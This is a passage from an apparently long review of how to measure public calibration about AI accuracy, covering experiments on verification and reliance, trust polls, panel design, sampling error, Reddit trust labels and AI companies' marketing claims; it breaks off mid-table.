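Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring results in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research political issues. Of those who had used one for political information, 87% considered it accurate.

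They then ran a randomized trial with 1,147 people, who rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by nearly the same amount with either method. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search users about 20.

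The trial could have missed a small difference between chatbots and search. In its statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support the user's existing views made no detectable difference.

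These results are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues. If a chatbot gives mostly right answers on well-known issues, people who believe everything it says will become better informed, even if they can't spot its errors. Luettgau and colleagues measured the combined effect of the chatbots' accuracy and people's reliance on them, so their result doesn't show that people can judge individual answers. The result might not apply to obscure or recent topics, where chatbots err more. Many search engines now show AI summaries, which makes it harder to repeat a comparison between AI and ordinary search.

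High accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will benefit. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. Some of this drop must have occurred in the conversation, for example if people left out symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion, so a pollster who measured only the model's accuracy would miss it.

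### Warnings, highlighting and sources

Companies and public bodies now use chatbots to answer questions from customers, patients and citizens. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the right information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The customer could have checked, but people trying to complete a task may not think to do so.

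Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that research on such errors often mixes up: skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies they tabulate looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at skepticism. So when a warning fails to change people's decisions, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, became suspicious but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Few of the studies involved an organization's own chatbot, and none compared topics that people might scrutinize differently, such as refund rules and opening hours.

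General warnings have done poorly. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no significant effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, so the warning would have looked successful in a survey of trust, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced people as much as before.

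Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three measures with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Participants solved logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. For the estimates, the researchers had to decide how much weight participants had to give the advice to count as relying on the AI, and they reported results for three cut-offs. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but the measures generally did not improve people's judgment about when to rely on the AI. In some groups, people became more confident after a poor decision.

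A warning can reduce over-reliance and still make people's answers worse. Suppose again that someone disagrees with an AI 100 times and the AI is right 70 times. They follow it 80% of the time before a warning and 60% of the time afterward, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of over-reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Rate of under-reliance | 20% | 40% |
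| Right answers | 62 | 54 |

Over-reliance falls by 20 points, but the person gives eight fewer right answers. Researchers who evaluate a warning should therefore publish both rates, or at least the accuracy of people's final answers.

Specific help looks more promising than general warnings. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, describing where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The sources probably helped because, unlike a general warning, they made the answers easier to check.

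### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Surveys of trust are cheap and would be useful if trust predicted what people do. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured both trust and behavior repeatedly. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses, with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether people switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it.

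Srinivasan and Thomason found a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the rate of switching, but they calculated it after averaging all the decisions at each level of trust. If each level had the same number of decisions, and switching rose in a straight line from 30% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10, the correlation would be 1 across levels but only about 0.25 across individual decisions. So trust may predict a group's behavior well even if it is a poor predictor of a person's next decision.

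Trust affected both kinds of error. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Raising everyone's trust would therefore reduce one error and increase the other, unless people also became better at telling good advice from bad.

The timing and subject of the trust question probably matter a great deal. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about the AI they were using, moments before their next decision. They cite earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance. A national poll question about trust in "AI" comes closer to measuring that general tendency, so it may predict little about what someone does with a particular chatbot's answer on a particular day.

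People can also rely on an AI that they say is unreliable. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose adviser had always been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback but still rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, yet they followed the two equally.

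Satisfaction is also a poor substitute. Blanchard and colleagues describe a car-shopping experiment in which people were happier with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

Records of behavior can't replace the trust question either. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from what people did during the experiment, but none was accurate enough to identify moments of high or low trust. Using people's own ratings let them adapt the help to the person. Showing reasons the AI might be wrong, but only when people rated their trust above 8, reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. A forced ten-second pause also helped.

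### Checking in ordinary use

People in experiments may be more careful than usual because they have been told to think about a question. Browsing records show what people do when nobody has set them a task. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults shared their browsing from March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

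| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | not applicable |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% measures clicks on a summary's sources, not the share of people who check. Someone might check by opening an ordinary result, searching again or going straight to a website they know, all of which Pew Research Center would have put in other categories. Pew also collected at most three sources per summary, so it could have missed clicks on any others. It reran the March searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some users may have originally seen a different page. Conversely, people who open a source may want to read more without doubting the summary.

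The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries cause people to click less. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Many people who type one or two words may want to reach a particular website, and would click a link whether or not a summary appeared.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also finds that people very rarely open the sources cited in summaries. It uses the same categories as the Pew analysis and reports the same 15% for pages without a summary, so it probably draws on the same records rather than data from 2026. Habits may also differ between groups. A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 72% of adults under 30 read AI summaries, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over, but these figures don't show which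 group checks them more.

AI companies can see whether users challenge an answer within a conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. It reported that users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%. Another AI model classified the conversations, and the sample included only those with several exchanges, so it left out people who read one answer and stopped.

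Users checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points, when Claude produced something like a document or a program. This implies rates of about 5.5% for these conversations and 9.2% for the rest. Polished work may discourage checking, but Anthropic points out that users may have checked it outside the conversation, such as by testing a program or showing a document to a colleague.

Anthropic's later interviews suggest that a lot of checking happens outside the conversation with the AI. For *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for a course on using AI, and 51% described checking Claude's work against something else, such as a document, a test or another person. Most were experienced users and all had volunteered, so the general public probably checks less. The barrier they mentioned most often was a lack of expertise rather than time,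 and a reminder to check would do little for someone who doesn't know what a good answer looks like.

Surveys of the general workforce depend on people's own accounts. Ryser and colleagues report that in the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey, 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without checking it, and over half said that relying on it too much had led to mistakes at work. They also cite a survey by the accounting firm EY, in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly check what AI produces (27% in Germany). An employee who checks nine answers out of ten could truthfully report both relying on AI without checking and checking regularly. Respondents may also claim to check more than they do, because it sounds responsible.

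Researchers can observe checking directly by building it into an experiment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants a button that opened a Google search for the question they were working on, and used a browser extension to record which tab they had open. Participants agreed to the recording beforehand and could delete addresses from it. In a pilot, the button led to a simple search engine without AI summaries, but people ignored it and went to Google. The researchers then sent participants to a version of Google's results without AI summaries, since checking one AI answer against another might only repeat the error. A visible button probably prompts some checks that people wouldn't otherwise make, so such an experiment is likely to overstate how often people check in daily life.

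### When not checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, and most errors do little harm. Let *a* be a person's believed accuracy, *d* the chance that a check would catch an error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. If only the money or time at stake matters, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors. The table shows how much time a wrong answer would have to waste for the check to be worth making.

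| Believed accuracy | Smallest loss that justifies a two-minute check |
|---|---|
| 71% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 22 minutes |
| 95% | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Someone who wants to know which actor was in a film can reasonably accept an answer that is 90% likely to be right. But the Arizona voter with the unverified signature could lose their vote by relying on a wrong answer. Even if the voter believes that 95% of such answers are right, a ten-minute call to the county office is worthwhile if losing the vote would be worse than losing 3 hours 42 minutes.

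The table also shows that overestimating AI can lead people to skip checks worth making. Someone who thinks AI is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 71% of the time, will skip a two-minute check if an error would waste between 8 and 44 minutes.

Some people already rely on AI less when the stakes are higher. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. This approach is sensible as long as the person can tell which questions are important, but it doesn't account for harm to others. Someone who posts an unchecked answer online may lose nothing when a stranger acts on it.

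A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence that the public overestimates AI. Researchers would learn more by testing whether people check more when errors are more likely or have worse consequences. An experimenter could offer a random half of participants $0.10 for each right answer and the other half $2. Everyone would see AI answers on two subjects, one where the AI is right 95% of the time and one where it is right 70% of the time. If people pressed the search button equally often in all four cases, they would be ignoring both the stakes and the AI's accuracy. If they pressed it more for the larger reward but equally for both subjects, they would be responding to the stakes without knowing where the AI tends to fail.

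## Following public calibration over time

Both parts of the accuracy gap, believed and actual accuracy, can change between surveys. For example, believed accuracy might rise by 5 points over a year while actual accuracy rises by more.

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| Accuracy gap | −10 points | −17 points | −7 points |

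The public thinks more highly of AI than it did a year earlier, and it is less well calibrated. In general,

change in gap = change in believed accuracy − change in measured accuracy

A pollster who repeats only the survey learns that belief rose 5 points, but not how the gap between belief and accuracy changed. If measured accuracy had stayed at 80%, that rise would have halved the gap from −10 to −5 points. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy again for each wave, or round, of the survey.

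Researchers should also track how widely beliefs vary, because an average can hide individual errors. If the average gap stays at −10 points but the standard deviation of people's answers falls from 25 points to 15, the average squared distance from the truth falls from 725 to 325.

Measured accuracy can change within months. When States United tested answers to voters' questions in late 2025, the error rate was 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. In a second round in early 2026, neither made any verifiable factual errors. The first round was preliminary, so changes in the test may explain some of the improvement.

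American opinion hardly changed over a similar period. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked adults how often they think they can trust information from AI, and Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated the question 11 months later.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |

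Phrases like these are a poor measure of how accurate people believe AI is, but they can be a better measure of whether that belief is rising or falling. If the four answers mean 5%, 25%, 70% and 95%, the average falls from 31% to 30%. If they mean 20%, 50%, 90% and 98%, it falls from 52% to 51%. Either way, the fall is a little over 1 point. The comparison is valid only if people meant the same thing by each phrase in both years. If AI became more accurate at the tasks they had in mind, the gap moved in the negative direction while trust barely changed.

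### New people or the same people

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time, while in a panel they ask the same people again. If average belief is 70% in both waves, nobody may have changed their mind, or half the public may have gone up 10 points and the other half down 10. Only a panel can distinguish these cases and so show individuals learning.

The main weakness of panels is that people drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose a panel starts with 500 chatbot users who believe 80% of answers are right and 500 non-users who believe 60% are. The average is 70%. If 90% of the users and 60% of the non-users return for the second wave, the average rises to 72%, though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the two waves using only the 750 people who answered both removes the false rise, but those 750 no longer represent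 the public unless the pollster reweights them.

Being surveyed can also teach people. Someone who has estimated how often ChatGPT is right may start to notice its mistakes, and someone who rated eight answers may look them up afterward. The pollster can test for this by adding new people at each wave and comparing them with returning members. If newcomers say 74% on average and otherwise similar returning members say 70%, taking part has probably lowered the members' estimates. For the same reason, the pollster shouldn't tell members which answers were right until they leave the panel.

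Random error in people's answers can look like learning too. Suppose everyone believes the correct figure, 75%, but some people carelessly type 95% in the first wave. Most of them will give a figure closer to 75% next time. A researcher who followed only the people furthest from the truth would conclude that they had learned. The average squared distance for the whole panel avoids this problem, because new careless answers replace the old ones.

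Gottfried and colleagues surveyed only members of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing pool of people who answer its surveys. Despite the panel's name, Pew's published trends are in effect repeated cross-sections, because they compare the averages of whichever members took part each time. If Pew linked the answers of members who happened to take part in two waves, those members could also serve as a true panel at almost no extra cost.

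A rotating panel is a good compromise. Each person stays for, say, three waves, and a third of the sample is new each time. Researchers can see how individuals change, and the new members keep the sample representative.

### How large a change has to be

For two separate samples of *n* people, whose answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% margin of error for the change in the average is

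1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With 1,000 people per wave and a standard deviation of 25 points, a pollster can't distinguish a measured change of less than 2.2 points from chance. The pollster would detect a true change of exactly 2.2 points only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 1,100 people per wave for a 3-point change, 2,450 for a 2-point change, and 9,800 for a 1-point change.

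Real surveys are less precise than this because pollsters must give some respondents more weight than others. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026 and reports a margin of error of 4.1 points for percentages. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.0. The 1,036 interviews are therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 570, and the smallest change in believed accuracy that a similar survey could detect would be about 3 points instead of 2.2.

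A panel measures change more precisely than separate samples because lasting differences between people cancel out. If people's answers in the two waves correlate at 0.6, the margin of error for 1,000 people falls from 2.2 points to 1.4.

The audit also adds sampling error. In the example at the start of this section, grading 1,000 answers per wave would give the 12-point rise in measured accuracy a margin of 3.0 points. Combined with the survey's margin of 2.2 points, this would give the change in the gap a margin of √(2.2² + 3.0²), or 3.7 points, which the 7-point fall would still exceed. Grading another 1,000 answers per wave would reduce the combined margin to about 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for interviewing another 1,000 people.

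Trends within small groups need more caution. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) says that women became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with the share who expected it to make society worse rising from 51% in August 2025 to 59% in November. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents, so roughly 550 were women. If weighting reduced precision as much in these surveys as in the AP-NORC poll, the margin of error for the change is about 8 points, as large as the change. NORC also looked for changes in 16 groups. Even if opinion had been stable in all of them, and the groups were independent, there would be a 56% chance of a false alarm in at least one.

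### Series that disagree

AP-NORC found that Americans have become more confident in AI's information since 2024. Quinnipiac found almost no change. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on Morning Consult polls, found that trust in AI had fallen.

| | AP-NORC | Quinnipiac University | Laughlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual | How often people can trust AI's information | How much people trust AI in general |
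| Dates | 2024 and July–August 2026 | April 2025 and March 2026 | August 2025 and May 2026 |
| Mode | Almost all online in 2026 | Telephone | Online |
| Least trusting answers | "Not very" or "not at all" confident: about two-thirds, then 49% | "Hardly ever": 24%, then 27% | "Do not trust at all": 27%, then 36% |

The 2024 figure comes from the poll that Fortune covered. The changes that AP-NORC and Morning Consult found are both too large to be chance, but they may be compatible because the polls cover different periods. Morning Consult also tracks net trust in AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who don't. The average for ten leading brands was about 6 in early 2025, peaked at 12 in October and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. If confidence in AI's information followed a similar path, it would show a rise from 2024 to 2026 but a fall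 if measured from August 2025.

The three questions also differ in subject. Laughlin points out that the fall in trust began amid news of deepfakes, layoffs blamed on AI, and privacy and mental health incidents involving chatbots. Someone could trust "AI" less for these reasons and still think its answers are right more often than before. The AP-NORC question is the most relevant to calibration because it is about factual reliability.

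Other figures in *The AI Trust Report* suggest that trust can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 10 in India and fell by 1.4 in the United States. ChatGPT's accuracy may well differ between languages, but it is unlikely to have improved in Indonesian while getting worse in English. Among Americans, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. There is no obvious reason why chatbots would have become less accurate for Democrats. Many people also have no opinion of these brands (73% for Anthropic), so net trust can change just because more people form an opinion.

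### Which series could be paired with an audit

None of these series collects percentage estimates, so an auditor can't calculate an accuracy gap from them. West Health-Gallup is probably the closest, because its question specifies both accuracy and a subject. Its 5,630 respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of AI health information on a five-point scale from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust". If the survey also collected a numerical accuracy estimate for a named chatbot, an auditor could grade that chatbot's health answers in the same month to calculate the gap.

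NORC's series on health has a different limitation, in that its first survey compared trust in AI with trust in other sources. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports that 27% of the 1,096 adults surveyed in October 2025 had used AI for health information. The survey also found that 6% trusted AI more than their own health care provider, and another 15% trusted it just as much. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, reports that use grew most among people aged 45 and over and first-time users, and that trust was slightly higher among people without regular access to care.

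Comparisons of trust in AI with trust in another source can change because opinion of the other source changes. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026. Trust in AI could therefore rise relative to trust in federal health agencies even if no one thought AI's answers had improved.

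The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* surveyed 1,051 adults online in its fourth wave, in December 2025. Its core questions and weighting have stayed much the same, which makes its trends easier to interpret. In the fourth wave, 34% had high or very high confidence in AI tools. But "AI tools" doesn't specify a product or task, and the researchers say they don't seek to measure how well AI performs.

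Pew's surveys on AI mostly cover use, awareness and expected effects. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) did ask people who don't use chatbots why they don't, and 45% said a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information. Pew didn't ask chatbot users a similar question, so this result can't show what the whole public believes. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who use chatbots for health how helpful the information is, and 46% said it was extremely or very helpful, though a helpful answer can still contain a mistake.

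The main series outside the United States have much the same limitation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed the British public in 2022 and 2024, mainly about the benefits and risks of particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition. The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI covers similar ground. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling program, have asked about use and general attitudes. The Reuters Institute has at least asked about specific products, surveying people in six countries on whether they trust particular chatbots. KPMG and the University of Melbourne ask how willing people are to trust AI systems, and found that trust fell between their 2022 survey and their latest one in the 17 countries covered by both.

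Adding a numerical question to one of these series would be cheaper than starting a new series. The pollster should keep the old question for at least a few waves. If answers to the two questions move together, the old results may give a rough idea of how people's beliefs about AI's accuracy changed before anyone measured them.

### Changes in the survey

A pollster who changes a question may create a trend or hide one. Pew found that chatbot use rose from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but it asked different questions in the two years. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user under the old wording but perhaps not under the new one, so Pew may have understated the rise. Asking everyone could have overstated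 it, if some people use Copilot but didn't recognize the word "chatbot". ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported the rise without mentioning either change.

Other figures support a large rise. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Pew's older question about ChatGPT, whose wording did not change, shows growth from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025. By contrast, the increase from 49% in February 2026 to 51% in June, with identical wording, is within the 2.4-point margin of error.

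If a pollster has to change a question, the best method is to give each version to a random half of the sample for one wave. Suppose average belief was 70% last year, and this year it is 73% with the old wording and 79% with the new. Belief has risen by 3 points and the new wording adds another 6, so a pollster who used only the new wording would report a rise of 9 points.

Changing the survey mode can have a similar effect, because some people give an interviewer different answers than they give online. Pew's panel surveys were entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024 and have since included some telephone interviews. This change is small because most people still answer online. West Health-Gallup warns readers to consider differences in mode when comparing its waves.

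Readers can also mistake a change in who answered for a change in opinion. In 2024, KFF found that 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in information from chatbots. Two years later, ABC News reported from a new KFF poll that 56% of people who use AI for health information were confident that they could do this for health information. These figures don't show a reversal, because they cover different groups and the later one is only about health. Even in 2024, only about half of the people who used or interacted with AI said they lacked confidence.

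### Changes in what "AI" means

Until 2026, Pew began its question about how much people had heard of AI by describing AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. Pew then dropped the description. When it asked people in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The University of South Carolina's researchers also conclude that ChatGPT increasingly stands for AI as a whole.

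The same survey question can measure different beliefs at different times. Suppose people asked about "AI" in 2022 thought of voice assistants, which they believed understood 90% of commands, while people asked in 2026 think of chatbots, which they believe give the right answer 75% of the time. The survey would show a 15-point fall in perceived accuracy, even if nobody's opinion of either product had changed.

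Naming a product helps, but products change too, and some disappear. A long-running survey could instead name a role, such as the free version of the country's most-used chatbot, and tell respondents which product currently fills it. The pollster would follow the accuracy of what most people use, and could separately report when the product changes.

### Changes in who uses AI

Average trust can rise simply because more people use AI. NORC found in November 2025 that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it in their personal lives.

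| Personal use of AI | Share of adults, April 2025 | Share of adults, November 2025 | Some or a lot of trust, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 12% | 16% | 73% |
| Occasional | 23% | 26% | 56% |
| Never | 51% | 38% | 20% |

NORC didn't ask about trust in April. If trust within each group had been the same then as in November, the change in use alone would have raised the share of adults who trust AI's information from 43% in April to 50% in November. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a single survey can't show whether people came to trust AI by using it or began using it because they already trusted it. A panel that recorded people's trust before they started using AI could show which came first.

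Pollsters should report users and non-users separately, but doing so can also mislead. Suppose chatbot use grows from 33% to 49% of adults, as in Pew's surveys, and the new users believe 70% of answers are right. They are less optimistic than existing users but more optimistic than the people who still don't use chatbots. Their move from one group to the other lowers the average estimate in both, even though nobody has changed their mind.

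| | Average belief before | Average belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 85% | 80% |
| Non-users | 55% | 50% |
| All adults | 65% | 65% |

Belief falls by 5 points among both users and non-users but doesn't change overall. A newspaper could truthfully report that both groups had lost faith in AI, and its readers would wrongly conclude that adults overall had lost faith. Reporting the figure for all adults prevents this mistake.

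The same process may explain a finding from South Carolina, where researchers report that the share of non-users who cite lack of trust as a reason for not using AI doubled in a year. As people who lacked only access or skill start using AI, those who distrust it make up a larger share of the remaining non-users, even if no one has become more distrustful.

### Reddit posts

Researchers can use social media posts to study periods when nobody ran a survey. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, covering November 2022 to June 2025. Paid annotators, five per post, judged whether each of 2,690 posts expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three annotators agreed, tested several AI models against these labels, and had GPT-5.1 label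 the full collection.

| | Posts labeled by people | All posts, labeled by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 36% | 31% |
| Distrust | 44% | 26% |
| Neither | 17% | 41% |
| Both | 3% | 1% |

Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that trust modestly outweighs distrust, but distrust was more common in the posts that people labeled. They describe those posts as a representative sample, so the two sets of results should be similar. Discarding posts without a majority label can't fully explain the difference. Even if all 463 discarded posts had expressed neither trust nor distrust, such posts would have made up only 31% of the sample. GPT-5.1 found 91% of the posts expressing distrust but only 80% of those expressing trust, which would tend to make trust look rarer, not more common. The 5-point lead for trust is therefore doubtful.

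The labels also measure something broader than believed accuracy. In one post that the annotators labeled as trust, a user enjoys having ChatGPT explain things as if to a medieval noble and adds, "My life becomes so much less mundane." In a post labeled as distrust, a user complains that GPT-4 is suddenly working badly, which would be a well-calibrated belief if GPT-4 had become worse that week.

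People who post about AI on Reddit tend to be younger and more interested in technology than the general public. Someone who posts every day also counts far more than someone who never posts. A rise in distrust in these posts could mean that users changed their minds, or that annoyed users posted more often.

Posts are still useful for finding out when a change happened. The share expressing distrust rose sharply around OpenAI's developer conference in late 2023, which an annual survey could not have shown. If people's estimates of AI accuracy fell between two survey waves, a researcher could search the posts to find when complaints increased and what they were about, then ask about those problems in the next survey.

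### Small studies of the same users

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. Some people left and others joined, so the waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52% (11 people) in the first wave to 96% (22 people) in the third. Some participants may have started using AI daily during the study, but enthusiasts may also have been more likely to stay or join. The researchers scored the answers that participants submitted, so the accuracy figures measure how well people did with ChatGPT's help, not how accurate ChatGPT was on its own.

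*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Rexin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, three times. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The students rated their trust in it before an 80-minute class about it, at the end of the class, and after a 10-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a large program. Trust rose on average. After the project, students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check and correct its work.

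Because the same students answered each time, the rise can't come from a change in who took part. But there was no comparison group, and the class included an instructor's demonstrations of Copilot, so the effects of teaching and experience are hard to separate. It is also unclear whether the students became better calibrated. They may have started out too skeptical and moved closer to the truth, or started out about right and become too trusting. The researchers could have found out by asking the students at each stage what percentage of Copilot's suggestions were right, and checking a random sample of the suggestions the students received.

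## Whether advertising of superhuman intelligence changes public calibration

People learn about AI from the companies that sell it, as well as from using it. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have heard that it is like an expert with a PhD. Such claims could plausibly make people think AI is right more often, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some people see an advertisement for superhuman AI, others see a different advertisement, and both groups estimate how often the AI is right. The available evidence is less direct, and comes mainly from experiments on what people expect when they think AI is involved and from the market for partly self-driving cars.

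### What the companies claim

Some claims are specific enough to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page from September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, and quotes a tester who found that the model beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. A week later, OpenAI wrote on a page for business customers, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in an internal safety test. Outsiders can't easily repeat that test, but the claim is still either true or false.

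An implied claim is one that people infer from an advertisement but the company never states. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* credits the model with "PhD-level reasoning" and cites a score of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many academic subjects. A reader who doesn't know the exam might infer that Gemini is as reliable as a professor, although it got 62.5% of the questions wrong. The score also doesn't show that Gemini is unreliable on everyday questions, which are much easier.

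Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. His remark describes how the conversation feels, but listeners could easily take it as a claim about accuracy. Elon Musk made a more direct claim about his company's Grok 4, calling it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines", as reported in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Researchers can't test this claim as stated because Musk didn't say what counts as smarter.

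Other claims are probably puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that the law does not treat it as a factual claim. OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work, and there is no agreed test for it.

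The boundaries between these categories are blurred. OpenAI also credits Astra with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", and at least speed and accuracy can be measured. In its forum post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI wrote, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." One failed task would refute the literal claim. Most readers probably don't take it literally, but they might still conclude that Astra can do nearly everything.

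Some of the boldest language describes products that don't exist yet. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises everyone a tutor "with a PhD in every subject" and adults a "superintelligent learning assistant". Nobody can measure the accuracy of a future product, but people might apply these promises to Meta's current chatbot, which often gave wrong or incomplete answers in the election test by de la Fuente and colleagues.

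A company's claims of superhuman ability could mislead people about AI's accuracy on other tasks even if the claims are true. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that human experts had failed to prove for decades. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. Someone who thinks this way, and hears that AI can prove famous theorems, would expect it to answer simple questions almost perfectly, such as when a ballot is due.

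### When persuasion improves calibration

An advertisement that makes people think more highly of AI can improve or worsen their calibration. Suppose measured accuracy is 90% and the advertisement raises believed accuracy from 85% to 92%. The accuracy gap moves from −5 to +2 points, so calibration improves on average. If people underestimate AI, raising their estimates reduces the size of the average gap as long as the rise is less than twice the original underestimate, but if they overestimate AI, any rise widens the gap.

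The same advertisement can do both, because people may start with different gaps for different tasks. The table below shows what would happen if an advertisement raised every estimate by 7 points, using the three kinds of task from the use-weighted accuracy example.

| Task | Measured accuracy | Belief without the advertisement | Belief with it | Change in the gap |
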